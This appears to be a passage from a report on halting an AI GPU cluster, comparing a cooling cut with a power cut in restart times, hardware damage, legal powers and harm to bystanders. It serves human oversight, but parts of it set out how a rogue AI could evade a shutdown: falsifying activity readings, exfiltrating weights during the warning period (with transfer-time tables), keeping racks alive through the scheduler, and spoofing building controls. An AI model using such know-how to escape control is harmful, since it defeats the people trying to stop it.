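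A rack also takes a little time to cool after it switches off. With the whole-rack heat capacity estimated earlier, 108,000 J/K, the temperature difference falls by almost two-thirds every 13 seconds. A reading taken two minutes after the rack switches off should be reliable.

The check is good at distinguishing an idle rack from one that is off, but it can miss a single working tray. If the two temperature sensors are each wrong by 0.5 K in opposite directions, the error is 8.5 kW, more than a tray with four GPUs uses. Missing a tray matters because running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one.

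### Network traffic and inspection

NVIDIA describes a GB200 cluster design with separate networks for traffic between racks, storage, ordinary management and remote hardware control, so an inspector can measure each kind of traffic separately. A training job that spans several racks sends a lot of data between them, so a lack of traffic on the network connecting the racks is good evidence that the job has stopped.

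A lack of traffic between racks is much weaker evidence that inference has stopped than that training has. A model that fits in one rack can run without using the network between racks, and sending its answers as text takes very little bandwidth. Traffic leaving the building is also a poor sign of training, because the GPUs mostly exchange data inside the site.

Lei and colleagues count a GPU as inactive if its computing and memory activity stays below 5% and its communication below 1 GB per second. This definition suits a study of wasted energy, but is too loose to confirm a halt. At just under 1 GB per second, a single GPU could send out a 2-terabyte model in a little over half an hour. An AI system in control of the machines might also falsify the activity readings, since they come from software on the cluster.

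Independent meters and physical inspections avoid that problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes verifying an emergency shutdown by measuring power and accounting for any on-site generators, or possibly by thermal imaging. If the site unplugs only its AI chips, cameras or inspectors can confirm it. The simplest proof the paper mentions is taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table.

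Confirming the halt once may not be enough, because a server that has shut down from heat often still has standby power for its management controller. Someone with access to the remote-control network may be able to switch it back on. Staff can prevent this by opening the racks' circuit breakers and locking them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes proposals for inspectors to continuously verify that powered-off hardware stays off.

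### Restarting the cluster

Staff normally restart the chillers or dry coolers and the facility pumps first. They switch on the racks once this equipment is running steadily and the water has returned to its normal temperature. If they switch on the racks too soon, the added heat can trip the cooling again.

They then check the rack loop for leaks and for normal coolant level, pressure and temperature. The data center operator NTT told DCD that its new service agreements for liquid cooling will also cover flow and the pressure difference between the supply and return pipes. Low flow through one rack might mean a blockage, trapped air or a closed valve.

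Network and storage come next, because the computers need both to load their software and data. NVIDIA's *System Control and Configuration* gives the startup order for a GB200 rack: the power shelves and the switches that connect the rack to the network, then the switch trays that link the GPUs, then the compute trays. Staff may have to restart the compute trays if they start before the GPU links are ready. Each compute tray checks for software updates as it starts.

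Finally, staff test the GPUs and reload the last checkpoint. The table gives rough estimates for each step.

| Step | Time if nothing is damaged | What could take days |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the cooling and cool the water and room | 10 min to 1.5 h | Failed chillers or controls |
| Check coolant, pressure and leaks | up to about 1 h | Repairing a leak and refilling the loop |
| Start the network and storage | 1 to 4 h | Failed disks or lost settings |
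| Start and test the computers | 2 to 12 h | Replacing failed parts |
| Reload a checkpoint and resume training | 0.5 to 3 h | A damaged checkpoint or too few working servers |

Some steps can overlap. The estimates for the network, storage and computers come mainly from Google Cloud's record of the July 2026 failure in the Netherlands. The storage clusters there came back one to three hours after the cooling did, the network after three and a half hours, and the last servers after about 11 hours. These were ordinary servers. A large GPU cluster could take longer because a training job needs almost all its machines to work together.

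Other parts of recovery often take longer than restoring cooling. In Microsoft's 2023 Sydney outage, the hall returned to its normal temperature 78 minutes after the chillers restarted, and staff had restored all power 100 minutes later, according to Data Center Dynamics. But Legal IT Insider's *Microsoft says insufficient staff numbers contributed to Azure outage in Sydney* reports that some services were offline for up to 46 hours.

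How long a halt lasts therefore depends mostly on how far the shutdown went. If the GPUs only throttled, they can return to full speed within seconds or minutes of the coolant flowing again. If they shut down cleanly, the halt probably lasts from several hours to a day. If the heat damaged equipment, the halt can last weeks, as it did at St Thomas' in London.

### What heat does to the hardware

Thermal shutdown is meant to switch a chip off before heat destroys it. Lower temperatures can still wear the chip out faster. Engineers often estimate this with the Arrhenius equation, which compares the rate of wear at two temperatures:

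rate at T₂ / rate at T₁ = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are in kelvins, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. E is the energy needed to start the wear process, commonly assumed to be 0.7 electronvolts. With that value, a chip wears about 9.5 times as fast at 95 °C as at 61 °C, so ten minutes at 95 °C would age it about as much as an hour and a half of normal use, which is trivial for a machine that runs for years.

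The equation leaves out other kinds of damage. Chips, solder and circuit boards expand by different amounts as they warm, so repeated heating and cooling can crack the joints between them. If a chip's protection failed and the coolant trapped in its cold plate boiled, the pressure could damage seals and cause a leak.

There is little evidence that a short loss of flow permanently damages GPUs. Vlad-Gabriel Anghel of DCD's training unit says even a very brief interruption could do so, and Vertiv gives a similar warning, but neither cites a test. The Binghamton test and CoreWeave's notices don't settle the question either.

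Most of the documented damage is to storage, as in Sydney and at St Thomas'. In Sydney, Microsoft's diagnostic tools could not identify the faults, according to Information Age's *Microsoft outage worsened by staff shortage*. But overheated storage often survives. In the Netherlands, four storage nodes shut down from the heat and were working again 2 hours and 15 minutes later.

An operator can't count on heat to disable a cluster permanently, and should not assume that all of it will restart.

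### What survives, and whether the weights could be moved

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. While the model runs, the GPUs hold a copy of the weights in memory, and that copy disappears when the GPUs lose power. The copies in storage remain, along with any saved checkpoints.

Even if heat destroyed some of the drives, the model would probably survive, because large storage systems keep spare copies. Copies of the model at other sites would be unaffected and could run as soon as someone, or an AI system with the necessary access, found enough GPUs there.

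Whether the weights could be copied out during a cooling failure depends on their size and the speed of the outgoing link. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, has 2 terabytes (TB) of weights. A full training checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, which guides further training, and might total 14 TB. The table shows how much data each link can carry at full speed.

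| Outgoing link | In 1 minute | In 10 minutes | In 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 0.075 TB | 0.75 TB | 9 TB |
| 100 gigabits per second | 0.75 TB | 7.5 TB | 90 TB |
| 400 gigabits per second | 3 TB | 30 TB | 360 TB |

In one minute, only the fastest link could carry the weights, and none could carry the checkpoint. In ten minutes, the 100-gigabit link could carry the weights, and the fastest link could carry both the weights and the checkpoint. In two hours, even the slowest link could carry the weights, though not the whole checkpoint. Real transfers are usually slower because other traffic shares the link and the receiving storage can limit the speed.

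A smaller or compressed model would take less time to transfer out. At half a byte per parameter, the same trillion-parameter model takes up 0.5 TB, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in 40 seconds.

The site's internal network is unlikely to be the bottleneck. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists two 200-gigabit connections for storage and management on each GB200 compute tray, so a full rack of 18 trays could in theory send 0.9 TB per second, far more than the outgoing links in the table can carry.

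If the weights are in storage, the transfer can continue after the GPUs shut down, for as long as the storage and network stay up, so the GPUs' ride-through time is not always the deadline. The air-cooled storage might keep running for hours after a loss of coolant flow, but it might fail before the GPUs if the chillers are lost.

Moving the work is harder than moving the weights, unless another site is already prepared. An inference service with a copy of the model elsewhere can redirect its users within a minute. A training job would have to save a checkpoint, send it, and load it onto a free cluster of similar size. One minute is probably too short even to save a new 14 TB checkpoint, because the storage would have to write more than 230 GB per second. Ten minutes should be enough to save it and send it over the fastest link. In two hours, the job could also resume elsewhere if a suitable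 cluster were ready, since loading took about half an hour on Lablup's much smaller cluster.

An operator who wants to keep the weights from leaving should therefore disconnect the site's outside links before or when the cooling stops. This won't remove any copies that left earlier.

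## Comparing a cooling cut with a power cut

An operator who can reach the racks can stop a cluster sooner, and affect fewer other people, by switching off the racks' power than by cutting the cooling. An authority outside the building has a harder choice, because batteries and generators can keep the computers running for many hours after the grid feed fails. The cooling plant usually has backup power too, so a cooling cut may be slower than it appears.

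### Four events at the same cluster

The table is for the 10 MW hall from earlier sections, which has about 75 GB200 racks and 50 tonnes of water that normally circulates at 31 °C. It assumes 12 hours of generator fuel and 180 tonnes of stored water for the cooling towers.

| Event | Time to halt | Share that stops | Smallest area affected | Duration | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator switches off rack power | Under a second once the switches open | Every rack switched off | One rack | As long as staff keep the switches locked, plus several hours to a day to restart | Little, unless other people's work is on the same racks |
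| Utility feed lost | 12 hours or more if the generators work, minutes if they don't | Nothing at first, then everything | One building, or everyone on the same line | Until power returns, plus the restart | Neighbors may lose power |
| Heat rejection lost | 4 to 23 minutes by calculation, longer in recorded cases | Nearly everything, unless the load falls far enough | Everything on the facility loop | Several hours to a day, or weeks if heat damages equipment | Other tenants on the loop overheat |
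| Mains water lost | 9 to 12 hours at full load, up to 48 with jobs paused | As for lost heat rejection | One building, or a whole district | Until water returns, plus the restart | Neighbors may lose water, and sprinklers may lose their supply |

Machines stop about 4 to 23 minutes after heat rejection is lost, depending on what shuts them down. The coolant exceeds its 45 °C rating after 3.5 minutes, and the racks' own protection may switch them off then. Otherwise, the chips begin to throttle after about 9 minutes. If they shut down after warming by a further 10 K, that takes another 3.5 minutes at full power, or 14 minutes if throttling cuts their power to a quarter, for a total of 13 to 23 minutes. In real halls, the first machines have taken longer to stop, from roughly half an hour to a little over two hours in the failures since 2023 with published times.

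A site with dry coolers would keep running without mains water, and one that generates all its own electricity would keep running without the grid.

The table leaves out the fastest kind of cooling failure, a loss of coolant flow, which can stop a dense rack within two or three minutes. Stopping the flow deliberately would be of little use. The pumps are inside the building, so anyone with the authority to stop them could normally have the racks' power switched off instead, which works sooner and leaves the coolant flowing to other racks.

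### What an operator can do on site

When a rack loses power, its power supplies hold enough charge to run the servers for a few hundredths of a second. Some racks also contain batteries that can run the servers for a few minutes, so staff have to disconnect these as well.

Most of the delay in cutting power comes from the time people take to act. If each of the 75 racks has two power feeds and one person takes 10 seconds to switch off each feed, the job takes 25 minutes. Five people need 5 minutes. Staff can save time by switching off power at the larger switchboards upstream, but a switchboard may also feed another tenant's racks, so they need an accurate wiring diagram to know what else will stop.

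An operator can also switch off the servers in all the racks at once by remote command. This is the quickest method in ordinary use, but unlike a switch that staff operate by hand, it relies on software that a rogue AI might have compromised.

When power is lost suddenly, a training job loses the work done since its last checkpoint, and storage systems may have to repair files they were writing. If there is time, staff can cut power to the GPUs first and then shut down the storage normally. Heat is a smaller concern, because a chip without power produces none and its remaining heat spreads into cooler metal nearby.

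Some computer rooms have an emergency power-off control, usually a covered button near an exit, that disconnects the whole room. It mainly protects firefighters and staff from live equipment. In the United States, Article 645 of the National Electrical Code allows simpler wiring in computer rooms that meet certain conditions. These include having a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in the room or in a marked zone, and a way to disconnect the room's dedicated air conditioning. Any UPS batteries in the room must be disconnected too.

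Article 645 is optional, and many operators avoid installing the button because people have pressed it by mistake. Where one exists, it could stop a hall in about the time it takes to walk to it. Unlike individual breakers, it switches off every rack in the room or zone. An operator who plans to rely on it should check what it disconnects, particularly if the UPS is in another room or the racks have their own batteries.

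In a rented building, the facility provider often controls the power and cooling while the tenant controls the servers. The provider can usually cut power to one tenant's area without access to the servers, so it has little reason to stop a shared cooling loop. They should agree beforehand on who may order a shutdown and how staff will confirm that the order is genuine.

### What an authority outside the building can do

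A government or utility can disconnect a site from the grid without entering it, but the backup systems are designed to keep the computers running. Suppose cooling and electrical losses bring the site's total load to 12 MW. A diesel generator produces about 3.9 kilowatt-hours per liter, so the site burns roughly 3,000 liters an hour. Twelve hours of fuel is about 37,000 liters, and a 30,000-liter tanker adds nearly ten hours. If the operator, or an AI in control of the scheduler, pauses most of the work, the fuel lasts several times as long.

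Grid disturbances affect large computing sites unevenly. Mughees and colleagues report that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, identified 26 events between January 2023 and September 2025 in which voltage disturbances led large electronic loads, including cryptocurrency sites, to drop more than 100 MW. The sites' demand fell by 17% to 95%. Some of the computing may have continued on backup power.

Cutting power further upstream affects more people. The 2024 fault on a single transmission line in Northern Virginia disturbed data centers at about 60 connection points across 25 to 30 substations, by Mughees and colleagues' count. An authority that wants to isolate one cluster has to disconnect the site's own feed.

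The chips last 23 minutes without heat rejection, compared with 12 hours on generators when the grid is cut. Cutting the cooling would therefore stop them much sooner, but the authority needs a way to do it. Chillers, fans and pumps get their electricity through the same grid connection as the computers, and their backup usually comes from the same generators. So when the grid fails, the chillers stop briefly, restart and keep cooling the hall.

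Cooling equipment sometimes fails to restart, as in Sydney and the Netherlands. If that happens after a grid cut, the cluster could halt long before its backup generators run out of fuel, but an authority can't count on this.

Water is the main separate outside supply for cooling, and cutting it off takes effect slowly. The towers in this example could run for at least nine hours on stored water, about three-quarters as long as the generators could run on stored fuel. Some buildings buy chilled water from a district or campus plant, as the engineering buildings at the University of Illinois did. The supplier could stop heat rejection there without entering the building, but every other customer on the same pipes might lose cooling too unless the supplier could close a valve on the building's own branch.

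Sending people to the site is usually quicker than any of these. If officials can get there within an hour and the staff cooperate, the cluster can be off a few minutes after they arrive. If the operator obeys an order by telephone, the shutdown takes only a few minutes in total.

Cutting cooling has an advantage over cutting power only when staff can't safely reach the electrical rooms or the electrical controls have stopped responding. In that case, a separate team may still control the cooling plant. Shutting it down would stop the GPUs more slowly than a power cut and affect more people, but it might be the only way to stop them from inside the site.

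### Who else a cooling cut would affect

Electrical switches divide a data center into much smaller parts than cooling pipes do. One rack's breakers control 132 kW, or 1.3% of the cluster. A 1.8 MW coolant distribution unit serves 13 such racks at full load, and the facility loop serves all 75 and anything else connected to it. If the 10 MW cluster occupies a third of a 30 MW building with shared chillers, stopping the chillers also removes cooling from 20 MW of unrelated equipment.

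The other tenants might even fail first, because their air-cooled servers and storage can overheat while the GPUs still run at full speed.

The transplant canceled at Guy's and St Thomas' and the trading halts at CME and Coinbase show what may be at stake. Other tenants can't protect themselves by switching off a misbehaving tenant's equipment. If cooling were cut deliberately, they would need time to move their work, but any warning would also give the target more time.

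A cooling cut and a power cut can both harm bystanders. If a hospital uses a model that runs on the cluster, it loses that service either way. With a power cut, though, an operator can switch off only the GPU racks and leave the hospital's own records system running in the next row. Overheating is also more likely than an orderly power-off to damage storage.

A cooling cut would be more selective if the cluster had its own loop, chillers and outdoor coolers, because it would affect only the machines on that loop. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests a related measure for people who favor the deterrence that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes: building data centers in remote places, away from critical civilian and military infrastructure. Sabotage would then kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate. A remote location would also help with a lawful shutdown,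 but it would make a power cut more selective too.

A cooling cut is also more dangerous for the people on site. In past failures, the air has passed 50 °C, which can quickly cause people to become exhausted or collapse, especially if they are carrying equipment. By the time the chips in the example throttle, the coolant is about 62 °C when it enters the racks and hotter when it leaves. Water at 60 °C can cause a serious burn in about five seconds, so a leak or a loose hose could badly injure someone. An overheated chiller may also release refrigerant, which can displace the air in an enclosed plant room.

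Switching off power can also be dangerous, because a fault in high-current equipment can cause an arc flash, an explosive electrical discharge that can burn or kill anyone nearby. Trained staff manage this risk in routine maintenance with protective clothing and set procedures. Lighting, fire alarms and door locks should be on separate circuits so that people can leave safely. With the power off, staff don't have to stay in a hot building to save the equipment.

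### Objections in the case of a rogue AI

The comparison changes if an AI system outside human control is running on the cluster and can respond to the shutdown. Some objections apply to any physical shutdown, but most are stronger against a cooling cut than against a power cut.

An AI in control of the scheduler could keep a small part of the cluster running for hours by switching off the rest, as long as the pumps and network kept working.

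A grid cut has a similar weakness, since a lighter load makes the generator fuel last longer. Opening the breakers avoids the problem, because a rack without power can't run at any load. An operator who has to rely on a cooling cut should therefore also cut power to as many racks as possible.

When cooling is cut, software on the servers can detect the rising temperatures. This warning could give an AI system time to copy its weights elsewhere over a fast link before the chips shut down. A sudden power cut at the racks gives no such warning.

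A slow halt matters less if staff first disconnect the cluster from outside networks, although copies of the AI may already have left. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four RAND exercises in which participants played US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so widely. They stressed preparation, including faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

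The exercises also showed how hard choosing a target could be. Participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. A selective shutdown is valuable when it is unclear who is responsible, because a mistaken order does less damage.

A powerful AI could run at many sites, which is why Axios remarks that it has no single plug to pull. Delaney notes that developers under attack might continue in hardened underground data centers or spread training across several places, but adds that computing power is now highly centralized and fairly easy to disrupt.

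Heat makes the largest sites hard to hide. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that frontier data centers are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. The argument is sound for a training cluster but much weaker for a finished model, which may need only one server. Shutting down known sites could stop a large training run or greatly reduce the number of copies running, but a few small copies could survive.

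Cutting power is also easier to coordinate if several sites have to stop together. Staff at ten buildings can open their breakers at an agreed minute. After a cooling cut, one hall might stop after 20 minutes and another after two hours, so a system still running elsewhere would get warning from the first failure.

**An AI could influence the building's controls.** Modern cooling plant depends on networked computers, and an AI with access to them could try to keep the cooling on or give staff false readings. It could also switch off the cooling, which would endanger other tenants. Losing these computers can leave staff without alarms, as it did at Nebius's site.

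Electrical plant has networked controls too, so cutting power instead of cooling does not remove this risk. The remedy in both cases is equipment that people can operate by hand and check with independent meters. A locked breaker is simpler to operate and check than a loop with pumps, valves and chillers. Staff should practice using this equipment before an emergency, so that they discover any switch that only works through the network.

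### Legal powers to order a shutdown

In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have tried to give ministers an explicit power to shut down data centers in an AI emergency. They proposed adding it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the country's rules on the security of essential computer systems.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled the Commons version, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), with 11 co-sponsors from several parties. It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to direct the shutdown of a data center, or only of AI systems that the data center used. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

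- someone or something had compromised an important network or information system;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the full clause as MPs debated it on June 16. The clause would have required operators to install the equipment needed to obey an order, set up secure communications with the minister and hold regular exercises, and would have made it a crime not to. Ministers could also have received powers to close premises and turn off systems themselves.

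The clause included some checks on these powers. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and an operator subject to direct action could have asked the High Court to cancel the requirements or order compensation. The data center could not have reopened until the operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

The clause didn't mention cooling. Its wording about turning off systems fits a power switch much better than a cooling cut, as does the option of stopping one AI system instead of a whole building. The exercises might have been its most useful part, because staff were slow to start shedding load in past failures.

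However, its definitions covered only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. A model still in training, or one used only inside a company, might not have qualified, even if it had escaped its developer's control. The minister would also have had to wait until a system had been compromised.

Remotely operated equipment for carrying out a shutdown order could create a new risk, because an attacker might use it too. In the same debate, the chair of Parliament's national security strategy committee told MPs that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. A secure telephone line and a hand-operated breaker would avoid most of that risk.

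Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords in September, so Sobel's clause evidently was not in the Bill that reached the Lords. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

In October, the UK government instead tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies, test their systems and penalize those that refused, according to Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), an opinion article critical of the plan. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment tabled on October 19 as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow. Neither article mentions a power to order a shutdown.

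Part 4 of the Bill might provide one indirectly, because it lets ministers give directions to regulated organizations for national security purposes. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes these as directions in circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests". Whether ministers could use such a direction to halt a data center depends on the final wording and perhaps on the courts.

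The Bill was close to becoming law by late November. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that on November 24 MPs rejected a change to one of the Lords' amendments by 278 votes to 93. A planner should check the final Act before relying on any legal power in it.

In an extreme case, Britain might also use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary emergency regulations when there is a threat of serious damage to human welfare or security and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations can authorize officials to confiscate or destroy property, so they could probably require an operator to switch off a cluster. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so using them against a data center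 would be untested.

At the end of 2025, no US federal statute expressly let the government order an AI data center to stop. The nearest power may be Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which allows the president to close facilities for wire communication during a war or the threat of one. It is unclear whether that would cover a building full of GPUs, and many AI emergencies would not involve war or the threat of it.

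California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. Companies operating large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for the machines that a customer used to train or run such models. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It did not specify whether companies should use software, power or cooling to carry out a shutdown.

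The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would have barred companies from deploying advanced AI systems that had not gone through a government evaluation program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would have controlled the release of a model rather than shut down the data center where it runs.

Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in 2025, is meant to protect the grid. It requires new sites drawing 75 MW or more, including data centers, to be able to reduce their demand when the grid operator has to cut supply to customers. An order under this law might not halt a cluster, because a site with enough backup generation can reduce its grid demand and keep computing.

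Congress and the states took up many more AI bills in 2026, and an emergency planner should check whether any that passed include the authority to order a shutdown.
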